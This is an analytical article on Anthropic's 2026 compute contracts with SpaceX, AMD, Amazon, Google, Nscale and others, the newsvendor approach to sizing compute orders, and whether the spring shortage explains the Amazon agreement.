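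The original contract covered capacity in two clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $45 billion over three years. Either company could end it on 90 days' notice. By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on.

Anthropic is committed to paying SpaceX much less than the $120.5 billion maximum. Neither side can cancel during the agreements' initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90-day notice applies again. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as those periods ended, the last contract would finish around the end of June. Seven months at $3.1 billion a month comes to about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum.

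SpaceX can end the agreement just as easily, which makes this capacity less secure than Amazon's. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) estimated that moving off SpaceX in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. The cost is probably higher now that the monthly bill is two and a half times as large. Anthropic may also be unable to find a replacement, since large blocks of chips rarely become available within three months.

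SpaceX is an awkward supplier for Anthropic because its Grok models compete with Claude. In January Anthropic had cut off xAI's developers from Claude, and Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". Gergely estimates that Colossus 1 made up about 45% of SpaceX's capacity and suspects that Grok had too few users to fill it. He also points out that giving Anthropic more capacity hurts OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time.

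SpaceX now has a strong financial reason to keep supplying Anthropic with compute. The yearly value of Anthropic's contracts equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That gives Anthropic some protection, though the protection would be weaker if Grok became popular and SpaceX wanted its chips back.

### AMD and the smaller clouds

On 22 July 2026 AMD and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would buy up to 2 GW of AMD's MI450 GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. Each rack holds 72 chips and 31 terabytes of memory, or about 430 GB per chip, three times as much as a Trainium3 has. SiliconANGLE reports that a rack has 50% more memory than Nvidia's newest equivalent.

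AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and use Claude widely in its software development. Much of that work will go into ROCm, the software that lets AI models run on AMD's chips, as CUDA does for Nvidia's. If Claude helps improve ROCm, Anthropic can more easily move Claude to the AMD chips it has ordered.

Anthropic also signed with lesser-known companies. The British firm Nscale will provide 460 megawatts at its Monarch campus in West Virginia (Kobie, 2026, *Reports*). The deal with the American company Lambda involves an unusual number of middlemen. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner, is building the data centre in Texas. Nvidia will lease it from Hut 8, Lambda will pay Nvidia for access, and Anthropic will pay Lambda (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*). Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. It is probably the tenant because a landlord's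 lenders would rather rely on Nvidia's promise to pay than on a start-up's.

Several contracts are too small for the table:

- Akamai, better known for delivering web pages quickly, will get about $11.6 billion over seven years.
- Volta will get $10 billion over six years. It had launched only a week before the deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*.
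- CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has a contract worth $6.8 billion.
- TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, has a lease for 401 megawatts.

The Nscale contract is one of the few with a published price, capacity and length, so it gives a rough idea of what these companies charge. At $45 billion for 0.46 GW over six years, it works out to about $16 billion per gigawatt-year, while OpenAI seems to pay at least $6.25 billion for a gigawatt-year of Trainium. Part of the gap may be because Nscale's chips are faster. Nscale also has to borrow to build, and its lenders take more risk than Amazon's. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the yearly value of the Anthropic contract is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so Nscale has to grow much larger to deliver it.

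At Nscale's price, Microsoft's minimum would pay for about 0.4 GW on average. Like Amazon's minimum, it probably covers much less than the full capacity announced.

Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations were still rising in the autumn, from $895.4 billion in the prospectus of 2 November to $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the later figure.

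### Anthropic Direct

Under a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic arranges its own data centres instead of renting finished capacity from a cloud company. It doesn't own the data centres. Partners find the land and power, then build and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first such site began operating in 2026 and that the prospectus names Fluidstack as a developer and operator.

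Anthropic commits to the building first and chooses most of the chips later. This order makes sense because buildings and power connections take longest to secure, while chips improve every year. A company that signs for a building in 2026 could fill it in 2028 with whichever accelerator is then the best value. Anthropic has less choice under the Amazon agreement, because it can choose later generations of Trainium but can't fill Amazon's racks with TPUs.

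In return, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would normally carry. Some power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years. The payments rise annually, and Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity. If they rose by a hypothetical 3% a year, the last year's payments would be about 75% higher than the first year's. Some sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic has agreed to cover the fuel cost without a cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's power purchases.

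The Broadcom equipment leases last five years, so a 20-year power contract could outlast four sets of chips. The power contract would also run twice as long as the Amazon agreement.

Forlini puts the rent under the five-year lease for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Rijo's figure of $161.2 billion for Broadcom leases may well be the same commitment with $36 billion of interest included. If so, Broadcom supplies most of the chips for Anthropic Direct, and the capacity announced with Google in April may be going into Anthropic Direct's buildings.

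Nearly all of these leases date from 2026. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had signed about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub, and by 30 June 2026 it had signed $321.4 billion. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed $417 billion of compute deals on 31 December 2025, but this seems inconsistent with those leases and the $54.6 billion of purchase commitments Anthropic had on that date. The figure in the prospectus more likely covers deals signed after the end of the year.

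### How Anthropic spreads work across different chips

Anthropic manages all this capacity "as a single, fungible pool", according to a passage of the prospectus that Rijo quotes. That means a request to Claude can in principle go to a Trainium chip in Indiana or an Nvidia GPU at Colossus, and the user won't know which one processed it.

A pool of this kind can serve more people than the same chips could separately. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic has 100 units of capacity at Amazon and 100 at SpaceX. A training run takes up 60 of the Amazon units, and chat traffic peaks at 120 units at midday. If chat could run only at SpaceX, Anthropic would turn away a sixth of its chat users at the peak while 40 Amazon units stood idle. If both kinds of chip can serve chat, the software sends the extra 20 units of traffic to Amazon, and no users are turned away.

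New chips from one supplier can help customers who never use them. When SpaceX's GPUs handle some of the chat traffic, they free up Trainium chips for companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Before the software can send a request to a chip, engineers have to adapt the model to that kind of chip and load it into the chip's memory. The software then has to balance cost against speed. In the SemiAnalysis benchmark, Nvidia's GPUs start answering sooner but Trainium chips are cheaper, so a sensible rule would be to use the GPUs when a person is waiting for a reply and Trainium for agents working in the background.

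Until Anthropic reaches the minimum in a supplier's contract, leaving that supplier's chips idle saves no money. An extra request is therefore cheapest to run on an idle chip that Anthropic is already paying for, even if another supplier's chip is nominally cheaper.

Some work is hard to move between suppliers. The saving from prompt caching is lost if the next message in a conversation goes to a different supplier. Anthropic also cannot easily combine spare chips at Amazon, Google and SpaceX for one training run without fast links between them. But it can free a large cluster for training by moving inference elsewhere.

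Anthropic has to keep working on this software because every new model must run on several kinds of chip, and AMD's MI450 will add another in 2027. A company that bought only Nvidia GPUs would avoid most of this work, but it would have had to wait for them along with other buyers.

### Suppliers who are also rivals, investors and customers

Like Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it with compute, sell Claude through their clouds and compete with it. All three also use Claude and charge Anthropic a fee when it sells through their clouds. Nvidia and AMD make chips and have invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic, but they don't sell Claude to cloud customers.

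A supplier short of chips might serve its own products first. Google needs TPUs for Gemini, its rival to Claude, and Amazon needs Trainium chips for its own models. But both companies own shares in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep supplying it. Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS. If Amazon delayed Anthropic's chips to help one of its own models, it could easily lose more on the shares than it gained from the model.

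Losing Anthropic as a customer would do Amazon little harm. The minimum Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon each year is only about 1.5% of Amazon's annual revenue, and its minimum with Google is about 4% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic has more bargaining power over Akamai, for which the figure is 39%.

The supplier-investors also have little formal power over Anthropic. Google and Amazon both hold non-voting shares, so neither can vote to make Anthropic buy more of its chips. Both companies' stakes are also capped, Google's at 14.99%. The share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the directors.

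Suppliers have more influence through the conditions on their investments. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to the additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer some of it. A revenue shortfall could therefore limit Anthropic's access when it most needs outside money. Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on chip deliveries, so weak sales at Anthropic would not cut it off.

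Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's investment comes back to it as payment for chips. Amazon's new investment could reach $25 billion, or 23% of the minimum Anthropic owes it. The equivalent figure for Google is 25%, and Broadcom's $42 billion of notes equal 26% of its leases. The suppliers' money helps Anthropic sign larger contracts than it otherwise could, but even if Anthropic took every dollar on offer and spent it all with the company that provided it, about three-quarters of the payments would have to come from customers and other investors.

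Having several suppliers made Anthropic less dependent on any one of them. It was able to rent from SpaceX in May without waiting for Amazon to finish its buildings, and a late data centre at one company no longer delays everything. Anthropic could also use competing bids to negotiate before signing, but it has much less leverage afterwards because its minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. If Google cut its prices next year, Anthropic could move work there from Amazon within days, but it might still owe Amazon for the chips it stopped using.

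### Amazon's share and the meaning of "primary"

Amazon's share of Anthropic's compute depends heavily on how it's measured. The table uses AIStockWire's count of the contracts that Anthropic can cancel only if the supplier breaches them, and The Information's count of gigawatts. The percentages are calculated from the totals.

| Measure | Amazon | All suppliers counted | Amazon's share |
|---|---|---|---|
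| All purchase and lease commitments | $110.0 billion | $900.9 billion | 12% |
| Contracts marked non-cancelable | $110.0 billion | $441.7 billion | 25% |
| Minimums at the three big clouds | $110.0 billion | $276.2 billion | 40% |
| Capacity signed for, October 2025 to early September 2026 | Up to 5 GW | 14.8 GW | 34% |

The 12% figure is probably too low a measure of Amazon's importance. The $900.9 billion includes contracts that may not run to full term. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total in the previous version could be terminated or depended on conditions. Amazon's $110 billion, by contrast, is a minimum.

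Amazon has the largest single contract in gigawatts, but Google is close behind. The October 2025 expansion and the April 2026 deal with Broadcom total more than 4.5 GW. If the TPUs due from 2028 are in addition to that, Google's chips could overtake Amazon's before the end of the decade.

Amazon is well ahead on timing, with a million chips already running Claude in April and nearly 1 GW promised by the end of 2026. Microsoft's contract started in November, and the AMD chips and the new capacity from Google and Broadcom start arriving in 2027. SpaceX was the only new supplier in the table that could provide a lot of compute within weeks.

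Anthropic called AWS its "primary" provider in April without defining the word. The description was reasonable if it meant the company that ran the most chips for Claude, or the one that worked most closely with Anthropic on training and chip design. It may still be accurate. If Amazon meets its year-end target and the new capacity adds to the existing capacity rather than replacing it, AWS will be running about 1.9 GW for Anthropic.

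AWS is probably no longer the supplier that Anthropic pays the most. At the price OpenAI seems to pay for Trainium, 1.9 GW would cost about $1 billion a month, a third of what Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceX by December.

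## The cost of buying too little compute and of buying too much

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months in advance, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). On that schedule, it would have ordered its April 2026 capacity between October 2024 and April 2025, around the time its run-rate revenue first reached $1 billion. By April 2026, the run rate was $30 billion.

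An order placed that early will nearly always be too small or too large. If it is too small, Anthropic has to turn customers away, slow its research or rent extra chips at a high price. If it is too large, Anthropic has to pay for chips that don't bring in enough revenue to cover their cost.

### Amodei's case for caution

Dario Amodei called this a "real dilemma" at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He also spoke of a "cone of uncertainty". Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025) reports that he didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, even though the company already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027. By October, the run rate was about $80 billion, higher than either figure.

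Amodei explained his reasoning more fully on 13 February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue run rate had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion. Amodei said that if revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

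His example leaves no room for error because Anthropic spends all its expected revenue on compute. Later in the interview he assumed that $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio Anthropic would need about $667 billion of compute for $1 trillion of revenue, and could still pay for it if revenue reached only $800 billion. A bigger mistake would be ruinous at either ratio. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, less than 40% of even the $667 billion bill.

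Amodei therefore bought less compute than the trend suggested. He told Patel that Anthropic had ordered enough for strong growth, but not enough to "capture the full 10x a year". The tenfold growth he mentioned in May was probably the top of Anthropic's forecasts, not the growth it had bought compute for, so the spring shortage was worse than you would expect from those forecasts alone.

Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's other predictions. Amodei expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years, and Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run one. Amodei replied that the technology could arrive on time but the revenue could come years later, because companies take time to adopt it. Anthropic would have to pay for the data centres in the meantime. He also said the world could not produce $10 trillion of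 compute by the middle of 2027.

In Amodei's view, an AI company's profit mostly reflects the error in its demand forecast. Suppose a company plans to use half its compute for customers and half for research. If demand is higher than expected, customers use some of the research half, and the company makes more money but has less compute for its next model. If demand is lower than expected, research gets more compute and the company loses money. Anthropic's accounts fit this description. Zinner reports that compute cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of its revenue a year later. The prospectus attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already ordered.

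### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses a sale for every paper they are short, and any unsold papers are worthless by evening.

Let Cu be the cost of each unit the seller orders too few, and Co the cost of each unit too many. The standard rule is to order up to the level of demand whose probability of not being exceeded is:

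Cu / (Cu + Co)

The rule comes from asking whether to order one more unit. If F is the probability that the units already ordered will be enough, the extra unit saves Cu with probability 1 − F and wastes Co with probability F. It is worth ordering if (1 − F) × Cu exceeds F × Co. The two are equal when F is Cu / (Cu + Co), so the seller should stop ordering at that point.

In this example with invented numbers, a company has to order next year's compute now. Each unit costs $1 million and brings in $3 million if customers use it, so the company loses $2 million in profit for each unit it is short (Cu) and $1 million for each unit it doesn't use (Co). The rule gives 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. There is a 10% chance that demand will be 100 units, a 20% chance of 200, a 30% chance of 300, a 25% chance of 400 and a 15% chance of 500.

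| Units ordered | Chance that this is enough | Average profit | Average profit if the company can rent missing units for $2 million each | Profit if demand is only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | $200 million | $415 million | $200 million |
| 200 | 30% | $370 million | $495 million | $100 million |
| 300 | 60% | $480 million | $535 million | $0 |
| 400 | 85% | $500 million | $515 million | −$100 million |
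| 500 | 100% | $445 million | $445 million | −$200 million |

An order of 300 units is enough only 60% of the time, which is below 67%, so the company should order 400. It will still run short 15% of the time, so a shortage does not prove that a company ordered badly.

The best order is smaller if the company can rent missing units at short notice. A missing unit then costs only the extra $1 million the company pays to rent it late, so the rule gives 50% and the company should order 300. It will pay the higher price 40% of the time, but on average it will make more money than if it ordered 400.

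### Where the rule fits Anthropic poorly

The rule maximises average profit, so it gives no extra weight to a loss that would bankrupt the company. In the example, a company that could not survive losing $100 million should order 300 units instead of 400, even if it couldn't rent any more later. This would reduce its average profit by only $20 million and remove a 10% risk of bankruptcy.

Amodei seems to reason this way. At the DealBook Summit he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which growth should exceed about 90% of the time (EconoTimes). If Anthropic bought only enough compute for that scenario, it would be far too cautious under the rule unless an unused chip cost nine times as much as a missing one. He more likely meant that Anthropic buys as much as it could still pay for in that scenario. In the example, a company doing this would order 300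 units, since it would break even if demand were only 100. This reading also fits better with his statement in February that Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth.

It is also hard to estimate what a missing chip costs Anthropic. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), while revenue was $16.3 billion. Each dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in almost $7, and under the rule Anthropic would order enough compute for about the 85th percentile of demand. But Anthropic spent about $9.0 billion on all compute, including research. Each of those dollars brought in about $1.80, which would put the best order near the 45th percentile. The best order depends on how much research each extra dollar of sales requires.

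Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research. That can't be right, because it is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year. The figure probably includes researchers' pay.

Unlike yesterday's newspapers, unused chips keep some of their value. Anthropic can use them for research, although Amodei thinks each extra dollar of research compute achieves less than the last. If demand keeps growing, customers may need the chips a few months later, in which case Anthropic has only paid for them too early. But a newspaper seller can correct a mistake the next morning, while some of Anthropic's contracts last for 20 years.

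The rule also takes price, demand and supply as given. But Anthropic can raise prices or tighten usage limits when chips run short, and it can't always buy as much compute as it wants, since cloud providers have sometimes refused to supply that much.

### What buying too little cost

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total compute spending. This capacity "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table combines Rijo's figures with those in Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, and in Nolan's and Deutscher's reports.

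| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | Just over $2 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Operating result before stock-based pay and charitable charges | About $2.2 billion profit | $2.46 billion profit |

Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

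Short-term compute hurt the profit margin more. The margin before stock-based pay and charitable charges fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan. If it had stayed at 19%, Anthropic would have earned about $750 million more in the quarter.

The $5 billion paid for chips that Anthropic used, so only the premium over the multi-year price was a cost of ordering too little. Deutscher describes it all as a charge, which makes it sound like money lost.

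Anthropic has not published the premium it paid for short-term compute, but we can guess at it from the company's accounts. If compute had stayed at its second-quarter share of revenue, the third-quarter bill would have been about $1.6 billion lower. If the premium explains all of that difference, short-term compute cost about 50% more than multi-year compute. The premium could be lower if Anthropic also did more training in the third quarter, or higher if it was already paying for a lot of short-term compute in the second quarter.

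It is also unclear who supplied this compute. Dina reports that TechCrunch linked the weaker margins to smaller cloud companies such as Nscale, but Nscale's contract runs for six years and Anthropic signed it only in August. SpaceX is a more likely supplier. Its original contract alone came to $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, and Anthropic may count it as short-term because either side will be able to end it on 90 days' notice.

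Anthropic was probably still better off buying the extra capacity than turning customers away, but each additional dollar of compute came with much less revenue than before. Between the second and third quarters, compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.27 of extra revenue per extra dollar of compute, down from about $3.10 between the first and second quarters.

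Some costs of a shortage don't appear in the accounts. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, says in Lauricella's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that when capacity arrives late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. Only the last is recorded as an expense. Usage limits reduced revenue by driving some customers away, but slower growth can have other causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the third-quarter slowdown partly to disappointing models and a strong new model from OpenAI.

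Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as the data centres in its Anthropic Direct programme open. Its margins should then recover if demand holds up, but its bill will be harder to reduce if demand falls.

### Why the published totals differ

In news reports, totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Contracts signed in the autumn explain some of the difference, and the rest comes from what each total includes.

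| Total | Date and source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | September, from a confidential draft of the prospectus | Planned spending over a decade with six partners |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October, Kahn's report on the first public version | Cloud computing from major partners |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October, Forlini's report on the same version | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity due in 2028–2031 |
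| Up to $750 billion | 26 October, Kahn | Cloud computing and leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November, first amendment | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September and leases that had not started |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November, later amendment | Updated total on a comparable basis |

Reuters reported the $518 billion figure in a story that KSL also published, as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The October version of the prospectus described many of the contracts but, as Zinner points out, left the totals in its table of commitments blank. Journalists had to add up the amounts themselves, and they made different choices. Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion from the same document.

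Forlini's total can't be compared directly with the November totals because she included the estimate for capacity due in 2028–2031, which Anthropic leaves out. The matching part of her total is $417 billion, less than half of $895.4 billion. Leases probably account for much of the gap, since Kahn got a total of up to $750 billion from the same document by counting chip leases.

In November Anthropic put its compute arrangements without fixed commitments at $150–175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding that to $900.9 billion gives more than $1 trillion in possible spending, but Anthropic has not promised to spend all of it.

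The best total for Anthropic's commitments is $900.9 billion, or roughly $680 billion without the contracts that Anthropic could end early or that depend on conditions.

### What buying too much could cost

Anthropic's commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, but only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Revenue over those 12 months would be about $68 billion at the third-quarter pace, or about $80 billion at the October run rate. So Anthropic could pay for the first year's compute with its current revenue, but would have little or nothing left for staff and other costs.

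Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September, and its public offering in November brought in about $79 billion more before fees. The total is about $225 billion, or three times the first year's bill. Mowshowitz calculates that before the offering Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

The bills will grow, however. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. After the first year's payments, about $381 billion remains for the next three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter pace. Rolfes cites projections of $190–200 billion for 2028, so Anthropic's contracts seem to match what investors expect. If those projections are too optimistic,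 Anthropic has probably bought too much.

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with limited or no notice. At the end of June, the company had $10.8 billion of revenue under contract, only about 15% of its compute bill for the 12 months from October. If a bank moves its programmers from Claude to a rival, Anthropic may lose the revenue within days, but it will still owe Amazon and Google for the chips.

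Lower prices would have a similar effect even if every customer stayed. If Anthropic cut prices by 20% and usage did not change, compute costs would rise from 58% of revenue to about 72%. Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk by offering businesses cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, so it gives up some revenue now to make later revenue more certain.

A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic's cash would last if growth stopped. It assumes that the company starts with $225 billion and makes every payment in the $900.9 billion total, with payments after September 2027 spread evenly until the end of 2030. It also assumes that other costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $18.5 billion a year, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges.

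| | Revenue stays at the third-quarter pace | Revenue falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $68 billion | $34 billion |
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 | $21 billion | $55 billion |
| Average yearly shortfall after that | $68 billion | $102 billion |
| Cash runs out | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2029 |

Overbuying would therefore take years to bankrupt Anthropic, even if its revenue fell by half. Anthropic could delay bankruptcy further by ending the contracts that can be cancelled, or by using the financing its suppliers have offered. But bankruptcy would come sooner if it kept signing contracts at the pace of 2026. Investors would probably lose confidence long before the cash ran out, which would make it expensive to raise more.

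Suppliers would bear some of the loss. On 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses on the lease if Anthropic defaults. The guarantee makes the loan safer for the lenders and easier for Anthropic to obtain. It also gives the lenders less reason to ask whether Anthropic will need all those chips.

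## How far the shortage explains the agreement

Anthropic signed with Amazon during the compute shortage of early 2026, so the shortage may have been the reason. If it was, Anthropic would not have signed an agreement of this size in April without the shortage. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done with plenty of chips, but its earlier orders and the contracts it used to get chips quickly give some idea.

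### Anthropic's own account

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that growth at this pace put "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure". It promised that the agreement would "quickly expand our available capacity", with meaningful compute within three months. Dario Amodei said the company needed to build infrastructure to keep up with demand.

Anthropic mentioned the strain only near the end of the post, after describing the 5 GW of capacity for training and running Claude, the Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon's investment. Amodei also said the agreement would help Anthropic continue its research. Neither he nor the company said the shortage was the main reason for signing. A company with frustrated customers has an incentive to present any new supply as a remedy. The post is good evidence that Anthropic was short of chips and wanted some fast, but weaker evidence that the shortage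 determined how much it bought.

### Why April

Neither company said in its announcement when the talks began. Anthropic tightened its session limits on 26 March and announced the agreement 25 days later. That would be very little time to negotiate a ten-year contract worth over $100 billion, even one that amended an existing contract, so the talks probably began before the limits changed. Anthropic could have seen the shortage coming by then, since its run-rate revenue had risen by more than half between December and February.

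The shares Amazon bought in April were Series G stock, from a funding round that Sacra says closed on 12 February at a valuation of $380 billion. This is weak evidence that the two companies had been discussing the investment since February, because Anthropic may instead have let Amazon join the round late. If Amazon paid the February price, its new shares had more than doubled in value by the end of May, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

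Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it was due to place a large order even without the shortage. It had signed large contracts with Google and Microsoft in the autumn of 2025, and it announced another agreement with Google two weeks before the one with Amazon.

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic "scrambled" for compute because demand for Claude Code and Cowork took it by surprise in 2026. This supports a link between the shortage and the year's buying as a whole, although the 11 months include the autumn contracts, which Anthropic signed before the unexpected demand.

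The early deliveries are the part of the agreement that the shortage explains best. An order placed in April would normally bring compute in 2027, yet Anthropic expected some by July. Amazon must have ordered those chips long before April. If Amazon had meant them for other customers, the agreement gave Anthropic chips it would not otherwise have had. If Anthropic was already due to receive them under its older contract, the agreement did less to relieve the shortage than the announcement suggests.

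### Why so much

Before the shortage, Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. It spent $433 million in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2025 it spent about $2.0 billion, an annual rate of $8.2 billion. Another year of fourfold growth would have brought that rate to $33 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The actual rate was $39 billion, only about 20% higher, partly because short-term compute was expensive.

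If spending had kept growing at that pace, it would have reached about $130 billion a year by the third quarter of 2027. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, so an order of this size would have fitted the trend even without a shortage. But Anthropic could not count on the trend continuing, and Amodei had deliberately ordered less than fast growth would require.

The 5 GW is also far more than Anthropic needed to serve its customers in April. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that each megawatt used for inference brought in about $16 million of revenue in 2025 and over $60 million by October 2026. These are presumably yearly figures. Anthropic's April run rate of $30 billion would then require between 0.5 and 1.9 GW, depending on which figure is closer to April's. At $60 million per megawatt, 5 GW of inference would support $300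 billion of revenue a year.

Anthropic was therefore buying for growth it expected over several years. The spring surge caused the shortage, but it probably also made Anthropic more confident about that growth and Amazon more willing to build for it. Anthropic's revenue had just tripled in a quarter, so it might well have signed a contract this large even with spare chips.

### Chips for customers and chips for research

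Research takes up most of Anthropic's compute. Less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for research must include costs other than compute. Forlini, also in Fortune, reports $5.6 billion for all compute in the second quarter, and the first quarter's spending of about $3.4 billion brings the total to only $9.0 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) confirms that total.

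Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for the cost of serving customers looks sound. It leaves a margin of 85% on revenue of $16.3 billion, the same margin Palazzolo reports in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The table uses Kahn's figure to divide the compute bill. The 2025 cost of serving customers is calculated from Kahn's report that this cost had risen 135% in a year.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
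|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | About $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 135% |
| Everything else, mostly research | About $1.3 billion | About $6.5 billion | About 400% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 283% |

Serving customers accounted for about 27% of the 2026 bill, and nearly 80% of the increase over the year went to other uses. These shares are approximate because the $2.4 billion may include some costs other than compute, and the other uses may include serving free users.

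Anthropic could in principle have served more people by doing less research. At this split, moving a little under a fifth of the compute in the second row to serving customers would have raised serving capacity by half. In practice this is harder, because demand peaks at midday and Anthropic can't easily take chips from a large training run for a few hours. But the limits subscribers hit in March depended partly on how much compute Anthropic chose to keep for research.

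Anthropic also has strong reasons to want more research compute regardless of demand. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up its own development, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Rijo quotes a warning, added to the amended prospectus, that the company may "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI can do more of the research, each extra chip is worth more to the company.

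Anthropic's demand for research compute explains the size of the agreement better than the shortage does, but it doesn't explain the date, because that demand was just as strong in January. The split also understates customer demand, since Anthropic was turning away some customer requests in those months.

### Why ten years

A shortage of a few months doesn't by itself justify a ten-year contract. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX better fits an urgent need. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes capacity arriving over May and June at a reduced fee, with either side able to leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could offer these terms because it had already built the data centres. Google and Microsoft, which had more building to do, got contracts of about seven years, and Nscale and Lambda got six.

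Contract length therefore seems to depend mainly on how much the supplier still has to build. Amazon also has to design chips and reserve factory capacity years ahead, which may be why its contract is the longest of the six.

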